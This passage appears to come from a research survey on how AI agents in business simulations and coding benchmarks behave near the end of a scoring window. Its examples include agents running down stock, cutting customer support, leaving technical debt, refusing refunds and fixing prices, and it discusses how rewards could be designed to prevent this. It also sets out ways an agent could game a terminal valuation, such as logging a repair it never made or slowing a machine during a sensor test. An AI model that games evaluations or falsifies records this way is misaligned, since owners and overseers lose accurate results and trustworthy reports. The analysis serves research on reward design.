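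Under these rules it was a sensible decision. The middle product takes seven days to arrive, so a unit ordered in the last few days can't be sold and loses $33. If a unit does arrive in time and has a probability p of selling, it is worth ordering only when

75p + 15(1 − p) > 48,

or when p is above 55%. An owner who could sell a leftover unit the following week would value it at close to the $48 it cost, and would order it on a much smaller chance of an immediate sale.

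The simulation ended after day 500, so the low stock harmed no one. Astra was planning for a real end, like the bakery that doesn't service its ovens in its final week. If a new manager had taken over on day 501, the company would have had little to sell for five to ten days while it waited for deliveries. At the previous rate of sales, it would have lost about $7,000–14,000 in gross profit over that time, and perhaps some customers.

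Yan and colleagues chose this run as an illustration after seeing the results, so it can't show how often agents do this. The averages suggest it wasn't unusual for Astra. Its leftover stock was worth $1,090 on average, compared with $4,000 for Rule, a simple program that restocks to the same level whatever the date. Astra also cut its stock at other times, so the end date may not explain the whole difference.

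Selling off its stock at the end explains little of Astra's lead over Rule. Rule's standard stock cost $12,950, so running it down would have gained Rule at most about $9,000, while Astra's average score was $164,000 higher than Rule's.

### Rescoring the old runs

Yan and colleagues checked how much the value of leftover stock mattered by removing it from the score of every completed run. The table shows average scores for some of the agents, in thousands of dollars.

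| Agent | Score | Value of leftover stock | Score without stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.9 | 1.1 | 115.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4 | 1.4 | 97.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.0 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Rule | −47.3 | 4.0 | −51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.4 | 15.9 | −330.2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.9 | 12.0 | −446.9 |

The ranking of all nine agents stayed the same. (The large leftovers at the bottom partly reflect companies that went bankrupt with goods still in the warehouse.)

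The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the clearance prices, but the agents might have behaved differently under a different reward. Each agent made its decisions knowing that leftover stock would count for something. If the agents had known it would count for nothing, they might have stopped ordering sooner. If it had counted at full cost, Astra would have had no reason to stop on day 490.

Rescoring also can't undo a sale. Astra had already turned most of its stock into cash, which the new score still counts. The adjustment therefore lowers the score least for an agent that sold all its stock and most for one that kept its shelves full. Yan and colleagues make both points and say that testing another reward or horizon would require new runs.

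### A company with no customers left

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses a stricter score, which is the cash an agent has after running a subscription-software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. Customers, product quality and reputation count only through the money they bring in before the run ends.

Each model had three attempts. In its best one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers faster than any other model in Chen and colleagues' plot of customer numbers, but it gradually lost them all by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers to the end and finished with $12.6 million. An owner would much rather have the second company, but its remaining customers add nothing to the score.

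The timing of customer departures in Sol's run doesn't fit very well with the idea that Sol sacrificed the company's future to have more cash at the deadline. Customers pay every 30 days, so one who left just before day 420 could have made at least two more payments. An agent interested only in final cash should have kept such customers unless they cost more to serve than they paid.

The end date could still have had an indirect effect. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, and matching them takes development spending that pays back slowly. That spending becomes harder to justify as the end approaches, perhaps even months beforehand. Or Sol may have lost its customers to better products regardless of the end date. A graph of customer numbers isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

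Winding down also wasn't necessary for a high score. Chen and colleagues tested a rule-based program that had no plan for the end and kept spending on advertising and development as long as it had enough cash. It finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the models. The program had an advantage because they had picked its settings from 24 combinations using the same simulated market. Even so, its result is evidence that Sol's shrinking customer base wasn't clever timing.

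Chen and colleagues also introduce a selection effect by analysing each model's best run, chosen by final cash if at least one attempt avoided bankruptcy. If selling off the business raises final cash, runs in which an agent did so are more likely to be analysed. Sol's other two attempts went bankrupt around day 190, so they provide no evidence of how it behaves near the end.

### Fable's plan for the last weeks

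Fable's best run shows in more detail an agent planning for the end of the simulation. Chen and colleagues reproduce a program it wrote on day 469 to forecast its cash over the remaining weeks. In the program, planned spending on operations, which pays for customer support and reliability, falls from $35,000 in week 68 to $28,000 in weeks 69 and 70, $14,000 in week 71, and $7,000 in week 72.

Operations spending falls by 60% by the end of week 71, and the loss of customers can explain only part of that. In the program's central case, about 15% of customers cancel when their payment is due, which would reduce the total from 7,061 to about 5,900 over the same weeks, a drop of about 17%. Poor support harms the company mainly when customers decide whether to renew, and many of them would now make that decision after the run ended.

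The plan also switches the product to a cheaper AI model for week 70 only, when 325 customers were due to pay, compared with 2,300 the week after. Fable's program assumes 8% of the payments due in week 70 would come in on the cheaper model, compared with 85% on the better one. On these figures, the switch would save about $140,000 in computing costs and lose about $40,000 in payments. The customers who left wouldn't have been due to pay again until after the run ended.

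This looks like boundary shifting, but a manager with no end date might have made the same switch. These customers each paid about $160 a month and used about $150 of computing on the better model, so losing them would have reduced later profit only slightly. The damage to the company's reputation might have cost more. Extending the run by a few months and asking Fable for a new plan would help show whether the end date was the reason for the switch.

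The program is also only a forecast, and doesn't show what Fable went on to spend. Little money was at stake, since the company already had $12.59 million and the central forecast was that it would end with $12.60 million.

### The 50-day version

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the end date, telling agents to maximise cash over 50 days instead of 500. None of the models they tested finished with more than the $1 million it started with. They take this as evidence that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal.

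A useful test for boundary shifting would compare what an agent does in the first 50 days when it expects the company to last 50 days with what it does in the same period when it expects 500. With the shorter horizon, it should spend less on research and on attracting customers whose revenue takes months to cover the cost of acquiring them. Chen and colleagues report only the agents' cash in the short runs, so readers can't tell whether the agents cut this spending or kept the same strategy and ran out of time.

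The low cash balances don't show whether an agent planned for the new deadline either. In Fable's best full-length run, its balance fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 because it was paying for growth that would bring in money later. An agent that ignored the new deadline and spent the same way could easily finish a 50-day run below its starting balance, and so could one that planned for the deadline but made poor decisions.

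The short run also ends while the company is still getting started, so it can't show whether an established business would lose its support staff or empty its warehouse in the last few weeks of a run.

### Counting stock or only money

A small change in scoring can alter what an agent should do at the end of a run. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The original version counted both money and unsold stock towards the final score, while Vending-Bench 2 counts only money.

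An agent might buy $300 of drinks too close to the end of the simulation to sell any of them. This lowers its score by $300 if only money counts, but leaves the score unchanged if unsold stock counts at cost. Fable's average final balance in Vending-Bench 2 was about $5,700, according to Chen and colleagues, so such a purchase would have reduced that balance by about 5%.

Counting stock also has a drawback, because an agent could fill its storeroom with drinks that nobody wants and still get full credit for them. The clearance prices in CEO Arena discourage this, but they penalise an agent even for keeping a normal amount of stock. The section on reward rules covers how to set such end-of-run values.

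If agents restocked less in the last weeks of Vending-Bench 2 than in the last weeks of the original, that wouldn't be clear evidence that scoring caused the difference, because the two versions also differ in length and in how suppliers behave. A better experiment would use one version, change only the value of leftover stock, and tell the agents about the change.

### Refused refunds and price-fixing

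An agent can also raise its profit by treating customers badly, which is easy to confuse with boundary shifting. Soltes and Jung's study of 20 models is about misconduct such as refusing refunds and fixing prices, neither of which depends on when the scoring stops.

If an agent refuses a $5 refund on day 100, it is $5 better off whether the run ends on day 365 or day 400. Agreeing with a competitor to keep prices high also raises profit for as long as the agreement lasts. An agent would have the same reason to do either if the end date moved. Both are still serious misconduct, and a developer might worry about them more than about an empty warehouse.

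The end date of a simulation can affect how an agent handles refunds and pricing. An agent that usually pays refunds within a day might hold back all the claims from the last week so that the payments fall after the final score. An agent in a price-fixing agreement might cut its prices on the last day because its competitors no longer have time to retaliate. Both would be boundary shifting, although customers would benefit from the price cut.

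A model's overall rate of refused refunds is therefore weak evidence of whether it games deadlines. To test this, a researcher would have to compare refund claims of the same kind at different distances from the end of the simulation, then change when the simulation ends to see whether the pattern shifts too.

### When agents just get worse

Late changes in behaviour can also be mistakes. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models each run online shops for five simulated years, starting with ¥100,000 each time. The score counts money in the bank and payments still being processed, but not stock. The agents buy from 576 suppliers, 152 of which are fraudulent. The fraudulent suppliers overcharge, deliver only 60–70% of what the agent paid for, or send defective goods that customers return.

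For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed deals later in the year than earlier. Bargaining with honest suppliers also got worse for 16 of the models. The agents could have stopped caring about supplier quality because the year was nearly over, but these trends alone don't establish that.

The timing of the losses makes that unlikely. An agent pays an inflated price immediately, and a short delivery leaves it with less to sell. Defective goods come back within three to seven days of being shipped to customers, and the final accounts include returns still on their way. The agent can't push these costs past the end of the year, so it finishes with less money.

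Fan and colleagues suggest three reasons for the worse bargaining, but their experiment can't show which of them are responsible. When an agent's working text gets too long, the system deletes the oldest messages, which may include prices the agent paid earlier. Agents can save notes that aren't deleted, but they seldom do. The models receive no training during the year, so they can improve only by reasoning about their own records. Suppliers also retire after filling a certain number of orders, so an agent may lose a supplier whose lowest price it had learned.

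Another late change is harder to interpret. Missed two-day shipping deadlines clustered in the first and last two weeks of the year, and some agents had stopped shipping by the end. Stopping lowers the score, because payment for a shipped order counts even if it hasn't reached the bank. Payments take nine days to clear, so an agent might have wrongly assumed that those still pending at the end wouldn't count. In that case, the end date would explain why the agent stopped shipping, even though it gained nothing by stopping.

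The wider slowdown started too early to be mainly a deadline effect. Fan and colleagues found that the companies' growth dropped after the first quarter of the year and was flat in the final period.

### Did the agents only do as they were told?

One can object that the agent in the Astra example followed its instructions. Yan and colleagues told it to maximise cash and the clearance value of stock on a fixed date, and warned it that nothing else would count. An agent that ordered another month's supplies on day 490 would have misunderstood the task. On this view, winding down shows competence, and calling it manipulation blames the agent for the benchmark's rules.

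That seems right for CEO Arena, and it is also a good reason not to compare Astra with a manager who skips a repair and leaves someone else to pay for it. Shareholders don't tell managers that the company will cease to exist on 31 December, so a manager who acts as if it will is working against their interests.

But the reply depends on the instructions and on the end being real. Suppose an owner asks an agent to run a shop and says that they will look at the results on 31 December. An agent that stops ordering stock on 21 December has treated the review as the end of the business, and it leaves the shop with empty shelves in January, which the owner didn't ask for. If the owner had instead copied CEO Arena's wording and asked for as much cash as possible on 31 December, more of the blame would lie with the instruction.

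None of these benchmarks tests the first case, because the simulated company never keeps running after scoring ends. The section on reward rules describes an experiment in which the company does continue past that point.

A buyer who wants to forecast steady trading from Astra's final balance of $583,411 could first subtract the cost of restocking the shelves, much as an accountant would. The cost of lost customers or a neglected product would be much harder to estimate.

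## Coding agents and the costs left for later tasks

A coding agent usually stops when it judges a change to be finished. Someone then runs tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. If only those tests count, the evaluation window closes when they pass, but whoever changes the code next has to deal with any tangled functions, copied passages and undetected errors. Programmers call these problems technical debt. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) trace the term to Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing code that isn't quite right to going into debt, with interest due on every later change.

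The simulated companies in the last section disappeared when scoring ended. A software project can continue, so researchers can measure how an agent's earlier work affects later tasks.

### The same task from two starting points

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain from the histories of 50 Python projects. It contains 100 sequences of three tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Each task has tests that the agent never sees.

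An agent does the second and third tasks twice. In one run it starts from the code the project's developers wrote for the earlier tasks, and in the other from the code it wrote itself. The task, the agent and the tests are the same, so the difference in success measures how much building on its own code lowers the agent's success. Each task begins in a new session, and the agent knows about earlier work only from the code.

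Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two language models, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, and they did worse this way in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction, so the later gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

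A stricter measure also requires the tests from all earlier tasks to pass. Success on that measure fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. The table splits the pairs by the state of the agent's own code when the new task began.

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved (points) | New task and all earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
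| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Passes them, and hasn't already solved the new task | 619 | −1.1 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The 1.9% is low partly because the measure requires an agent that inherits a failing test to fix something it wasn't asked to fix, without seeing the tests. But agents also did worse on the new task alone, and the pairs with inherited failures account for about 92% of the 5.6-point gap.

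When the agent's code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' technical debt lies mainly in failed tests, and that passing code is as good a starting point as the developers' own. On the strict measure, their 95% confidence interval for the last row excludes a disadvantage of more than half a point. The evidence is weaker on the new task alone, where the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points. The two measures differ because agents starting from the developers' code more often solved the new task while breaking an earlier feature.

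### A mistake that spread to the next task

One of Pan and colleagues' examples comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of changes to code. The first task was to add a function that accepts such a list as text. The developers wrapped the text so that the rest of the program could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which removed the invisible characters that mark the end of each line, and the hidden tests failed.

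The second task was to let another part of the library accept text too. The agent wrapped the text correctly and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found and reused its earlier line-splitting method and failed for the same reason.

This harms later work, but unlike the parts maker's skipped repair, it didn't improve the score in the first window, because the agent failed the first task's tests too. The same is true of every failure that a second task inherited. There were many, because agents passed the first task in a sequence only about 43% of the time. A third task can also inherit a feature that the second change broke, and a benchmark that scores each task only by its own tests would miss that.

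Another example is closer to a cost outside the evaluation window. The first task in parse_crontab, a library for scheduling jobs, was to make the code work with Python 3, which had dropped a function name it used. The developers defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only where the task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for the first and second tasks. By the third task, newer code elsewhere in the file used the old name, and 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version.

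The agent did leave a narrower fix, but it might not have been as bad in practice as the benchmark made it look. The project's developers wrote the newer code knowing their own definition existed. Developers working from the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name as soon as they ran that code.

### Programs that grow more tangled

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems with three to eight stages each, 196 stages in total. The agent writes the first version from scratch, then extends its own code as each stage adds requirements. In one problem, the program first searches Python files for matching text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of code, and automatic corrections. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole first version will have a lot to rewrite.

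Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first, which they call structural erosion, is the concentration of complexity in a few functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which grows with every "if" and every loop. They give each function a weight of

complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of total weight in functions whose complexity is above 10.

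Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. If the agent adds a feature by extending the large function to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64. If it puts the feature in two new 25-line functions with a complexity of 5 each, erosion falls to 200/450, or 0.44, though the program may do the same thing in both cases.

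The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function that grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven options with nearly identical blocks of code instead of calling one helper function for all of them.

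Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the GitHub projects, and average verbosity was 0.44 and 0.19, respectively. Erosion rose in 53% of the GitHub projects over their sampled histories, and the increase per step was about a fifth of that in the agents' programs.

The comparison of levels is more convincing than the comparison of speeds, because one step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements, while one step for a GitHub project is the gap between two randomly sampled changes. Even so, some of the difference in levels may come from the kind of software, since the people weren't writing the same 36 programs as the agents.

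### Asking for better code

The standard instructions told agents only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software their code needed. Orlanski and colleagues also tested an "anti-slop" prompt, which added a list of bad habits to avoid.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
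| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

The prompt made the code much simpler, but mostly by improving its quality at the start. Quality still declined from stage to stage, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved. A different prompt, which asked for a written plan first, affected quality less, and each of the three models passed every test in a smaller share of stages. The two prompts raised the cost of each stage by an average of 12%.

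For GPT-5.5, the fall from 14.8% to 9.2% is about 11 stages out of 196. The standard figures come from each model's best run, so they may exaggerate the loss.

### Why one study finds debt and the other mostly doesn't

The two benchmarks agree more than their headlines suggest. GPT-5.5 passed all of a stage's new tests 28.1% of the time, but passed both the new tests and those from earlier stages only 14.8% of the time. So in nearly half the stages where it passed every new test, it failed at least one test from an earlier stage. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that failures carry forward.

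Orlanski and colleagues disagree with Pan and colleagues about whether untidy code is itself a problem, and the two groups measured different things. Orlanski and colleagues measured how the code looks. Agents passed fewer tests in later stages, but those stages may be harder, and nobody attempted them from a cleaner starting point. Pan and colleagues did make that comparison, but over only two later tasks. A developer's change in SWE-Maintain was typically 17 lines in one file, so most of the code an agent worked with was still the developers', whereas after eight stages of *SlopCodeBench* the agent has written all of the code.

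*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tests this more directly by changing how tangled the code is. After each code change, the paper's tool showed the agent which functions were too complex and which new lines its own tests had missed. A control group got the same general instructions without the measurements. On *SlopCodeBench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna finished with erosion of about 0.70 in the control group and 0.01 with the feedback.

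Removing nearly all the erosion didn't make the final programs more correct. Across four models, the share of hidden tests passed changed by −1.7 percentage points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). An agent can also lower the erosion measure by splitting a long function into pieces without simplifying its logic, and some of the tidying was superficial in this way. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models.

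Chapados and colleagues still expect simpler code to help in larger projects, which is plausible but so far only a prediction. They point out that current models already pass most of *SlopCodeBench*'s tests, which leaves little room for improvement, and that the benchmark's programs are too small and short-lived for good structure to make a difference.

Another experiment found that agent-written code made the next task harder even when that code passed its tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of some functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests and hadn't already solved the next task. An agent then attempted the next task on both the rewritten code and the original human code.

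Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. In 454 cases the agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, and in 64% of those it was the human version. Standard measures of complexity mostly didn't explain the difference. Changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors, and neither erosion nor verbosity measures those changes.

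This result conflicts with Pan and colleagues' claim that passing code carries no disadvantage. One likely reason is that Patel and colleagues chose next tasks that depended on the rewritten functions, while 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks were independent of the earlier ones. Patel and colleagues also used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models may also have seen the original projects in training, which would make the human version easier to work with. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat passing every test as proof that the code won't make later tasks harder.

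### What companies have seen

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a target of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each developer got accepted per month within a year. The number submitted per active developer roughly doubled by the tenth month, from 21.2 to 44.3. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and can't say how much of the rest AI caused.

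If the developers had reached the target with careless work, one might expect them to undo more of it later, much as inflated accruals reverse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but He and colleagues estimate that the number of reversals rose. At the April 2026 level of AI use, they estimate that a developer made 1.4 times as many reversals and 1.8 times as many pull requests. A developer who used to make 100 pull requests, including 5 reversals, would now make 180, including 7, so the share would fall from 5% to 3.9%.

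Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, by 2.6 times, but the data don't show whether they repaired old mistakes or new ones. Developers were more likely to submit a fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by nearly the same amount. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they acknowledge that counting reversals and quick fixes misses slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

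Human reviewers were also checking for those problems less often. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The pattern extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and finds that humans reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 points.

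Gullstrand Heander and colleagues measured how much untidy code adds to the cost of review. They had a set of AI agents review and correct 465 pull requests written by coding agents, and repeated this with three language models. They scored the files with CodeHealth, a commercial measure of maintainability from 1 to 10. For each extra point, the agents used 3.5–6.1% fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Moving from a typical unhealthy file to a typical healthy one would cut token use by 22–35%.

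The study doesn't show that coding agents created this cost. The typical pull request contributed at most 4.2% of the code in the files it touched, so the scores mostly reflect code that was already there. The association also disappeared after adjusting for file size. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues argue that poor design makes files long, but their data can't separate the effects of the two. One of the researchers works for the company that sells CodeHealth. Pan and colleagues compared agents' code with developers' code and found almost no difference in token use when an agent succeeded whichever it started from.

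### Would a later deadline change the code?

None of these studies shows that agents make later tasks harder because those tasks fall outside the evaluation window, since none changed where the window ended while keeping the task the same. In SWE-Maintain and *SlopCodeBench*, the agent receives one task at a time and doesn't learn what will follow, so it has no later task to plan around.

The agent could still have learned to neglect tidiness in training episodes that ended when the tests passed. But an agent might also write untidy code because it learned from untidy examples, lacks the skill to do better, or was asked only for a working program. GPT-5.5 more than halved its erosion when given the anti-slop prompt, which suggests that lack of skill isn't the whole explanation. This result doesn't favour the evaluation window over the other explanations, because the prompt changed the agent's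 instructions and not when scoring stopped.

An experimenter could give agents the same requirements and the same instructions about quality, then tell half that this version is the last to be scored and the other half that four more scored versions will follow. If the second group wrote code that was easier to extend, the belief that scoring was about to end would explain at least part of the technical debt. If both groups wrote code that was equally easy to extend, the debt could still come from a habit learned in training.

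## Reward rules adapted from accounting

In the repair example from the section on formal models, a repair on the last day of the evaluation window costs 4 and saves 10 afterwards. An agent scored only on results inside the window skips the repair, although the owner would gain 6. Developers could adapt several remedies from company practice. They can credit the agent for the value that remains when the window closes, move the closing date, adjust the reward when later results arrive, or search the agent's records for signs that it shifted the timing of outcomes.

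Researchers have built versions of the first two into simulations and training methods. The adaptations of holdbacks, clawbacks and accounting tests, and all the calculations with the repair example, are inferences from the theory and the evidence on managers.

### Credit for what remains

As before, the repair's score rises from −4 to 6 if the terminal value V is 10 higher for a sound machine than for a worn one. But the agent may also be able to raise V without repairing anything. Suppose V depends on a vibration sensor and a maintenance log that the agent fills in. The agent can give up 1 point of reward to slow the machine during the sensor's test so that it seems to run smoothly.

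| What the agent does on the last day | Reward in the window | Change in V | Score | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the machine alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs it | −4 | +10 | 6 | 6 |
| Logs a repair it didn't make | 0 | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Slows the machine during the test | −1 | +10 | 9 | −1 |

The false log entry is accrual manipulation, and slowing the machine is real activities manipulation aimed at the estimate. If inspectors check the log and cancel false credits, making the repair is better for the agent than logging a false entry only when inspectors catch more than 40% of false entries.

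A manager might think of a few ways to inflate an estimate, but training can try thousands and reinforce whichever raise the score. An agent can therefore learn to exploit an error in V that no manager would notice. Unlike an auditor, a developer can keep a simulated world running after the scored period under a standard caretaker program and use the actual result as V. This takes more computing time, and the result depends on the caretaker. For example, the repair adds nothing to V if the caretaker never uses the machine.

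### Valuing a factory at the end of a run

*Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) describes a simulated electronics factory for testing AI agents. Its measure of profit is the change in cash, plus what customers still owe, plus the salvage value of stock in the warehouse. Half-finished goods and goods in transit count as zero.

One of their examples shows why an agent's score should include money customers owe. Assembling four monitors one period later incurs a late-delivery penalty of 8 and pushes a payment of 200 past the end of the run. Final cash falls by 208, but profit falls by only 8 because it includes the 200 still owed. An agent scored on cash would have a strong reason to avoid a delay that barely reduces profit.

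The debts can also be larger than the profit itself. In a 52-period run, a team of agents built on an OpenAI model made a profit of 203,627 in the simulator's currency but finished with −15,503 in cash. Customers still owed 211,964, which the formula counts in full. If real customers failed to pay a tenth of that, the profit would be about 21,000 lower. If customers could default, an agent trained on this formula would gain by selling to anyone who promised to pay after the run ended.

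The formula also does not count the condition of the production lines, so a repair in the last period whose benefits come only later would still score −4.

Setting the right value is hard even for ordinary stock. Wodecki and colleagues compared planning programs in a small factory that could sell 40 monitors over ten periods. The programs received notice in the first period that they would be unable to buy chips from the third period to the sixth. Two of them planned only a few periods ahead and assigned a value to the stock left at the end of each plan.

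| Planner | Value of stock at the end of each plan | Monitors delivered on time | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few periods ahead | 1.01 × replacement cost | 28 | 1,131 |
| A few periods ahead | 1.20 × replacement cost | 40 | 1,732 |
| Whole run | Salvage value at the end of the run | 40 | 1,766 |

The planner with the higher stock value spent 40 more on materials than the planner that considered the whole run, and recovered only 8 as salvage. Including extra storage, this cost it 34. But the lower value left the factory short of chips, which cost about 600. With cheaper storage, the planner with the lower value also delivered all 40, so the result doesn't support a general rule of valuing stock at 1.20 times its cost.

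A small change in value can greatly change a close decision. In one planning problem, reducing the value from 1.01 to 1.00 times replacement cost changed the program's choice from buying 176 chips to buying 32.

These planners value leftover stock only up to the amount they expect to use later. If a reward had the same limit, an agent couldn't raise its score by overstocking, provided it didn't also supply the forecast of what the business would use.

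### Leaving investment costs out

A developer can avoid estimating an investment's later benefits by leaving its cost out of the agent's reward. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) mainly studies whether agents can predict how much of a budget they will need. In one of its test environments, an agent runs a consumer-electronics distributor for 22 weeks, in 11 two-week steps. The reward at each step is revenue minus storage and fixed operating costs, with penalties for unmet demand, overfilled warehouses and negative cash. Manufacturing, shipping and borrowing costs reduce the agent's cash but not its reward.

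A production order pays off four to six steps later, so Lin and colleagues argue that charging for it immediately would turn the task into a nearly short-sighted one.

If the repair counted as an investment under this rule, doing it on the last day would score 0 instead of −4, so the agent would neither gain nor lose by it. Earlier in the run, when the saving of 10 still falls inside the window, the agent would do the repair, but it would also do one that cost 40 to save 10, as long as it had the cash. In the distributor's case, the reward gives the agent no direct reason to choose slow, cheap sea freight over air freight. Only the penalty for negative cash and the end of the run at −$200,000 limit its spending.

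Like this reward, depreciation avoids an immediate charge for a new machine, but it spreads the cost over later years, while the reward never includes it. Lin and colleagues describe a variant that adds final cash and values leftover stock at its manufacturing cost. This variant does account for spending, but as described it counts most revenue twice, once in the reward and once in final cash.

### When shaping changes the best policy

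Developers often add extra rewards to give an agent earlier feedback. In potential-based shaping, the developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that these extra rewards don't change which policies are best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that this result covers tasks that continue indefinitely, and that tasks with an end need a further condition.

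Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why. Over an episode of N steps, each potential that the agent gains in one step disappears in the next, except at the two ends:

return with shaping = G + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

The agent's actions affect the final state but not the starting one. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second is better, but shaping makes the agent prefer the first whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends.

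In the repair example, the developer could set the potential to 10 for a sound machine and 0 for a worn one, with γ at 1. Repairing then scores 6 if the final potential is kept. If the developer sets the final potential to zero, as Grześ recommends, repairing scores −4 again.

Correctly applied shaping therefore can't fix boundary shifting. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, and that policy skips the repair. Leaving the final potential in place has the same effect on the agent's choices as adding a terminal value. This is a mistake if the task really ends with the episode, but it can be the right choice if the episode is only part of a longer job.

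*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps the final potentials on purpose, for another reason. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a distant goal, setting the final potential to zero gives every episode that falls short the same return, however close the agent came.

### Longer and overlapping windows

A developer who has no good estimate of later value can wait and measure more of it. A window that ends after the saving arrives gives the repair its full score of 6. But the agent has the same reason to skip a repair on the last day of the longer window.

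Longer windows also make learning slower. Suppose the business's daily profit varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5. To measure the repair's gain of 6 with a standard error of 2, a developer needs 125 ten-day runs with the repair and 125 without, or 2,500 days in total. With 40-day windows, more unrelated variation enters each score, so the developer needs 500 runs of each kind, or 40,000 days. A window four times as long therefore takes 16 times as much experience. Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing needed. (Training methods that work out which action caused which reward can do better than this simple comparison.)

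A developer could also use overlapping windows, scoring each decision on the 30 days that follow it, so that every decision falls at the start of its own window. If a repair pays off ten days later, the agent gets credit for it no matter when it made the repair. But the run has to continue for 30 days after the last decision the developer wants to score. A repair that takes 31 days to pay off never gets credit, whereas a single one-year window would usually include it. Scores for neighbouring days also share most of their results, so 100 overlapping windows contain much less information than 100 separate ones.

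Overlapping reviews of a deployed agent work less well. If an owner reviews the last 30 days' profit every day, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of these reviews, most days' results count 30 times but the final day's count only once. If the repair pays off after ten days, the agent skips it during the last 16 days before the reviews stop, compared with the last ten days under a single window. The agent gains less from each skipped repair near the end, but it gains from skipping more of them.

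### A random end

An agent can't plan around the last day if it doesn't know which day that is. Suppose scoring continues after each step with probability γ. A reward k steps away then counts with probability γᵏ, so its expected value is

γᵏ × reward.

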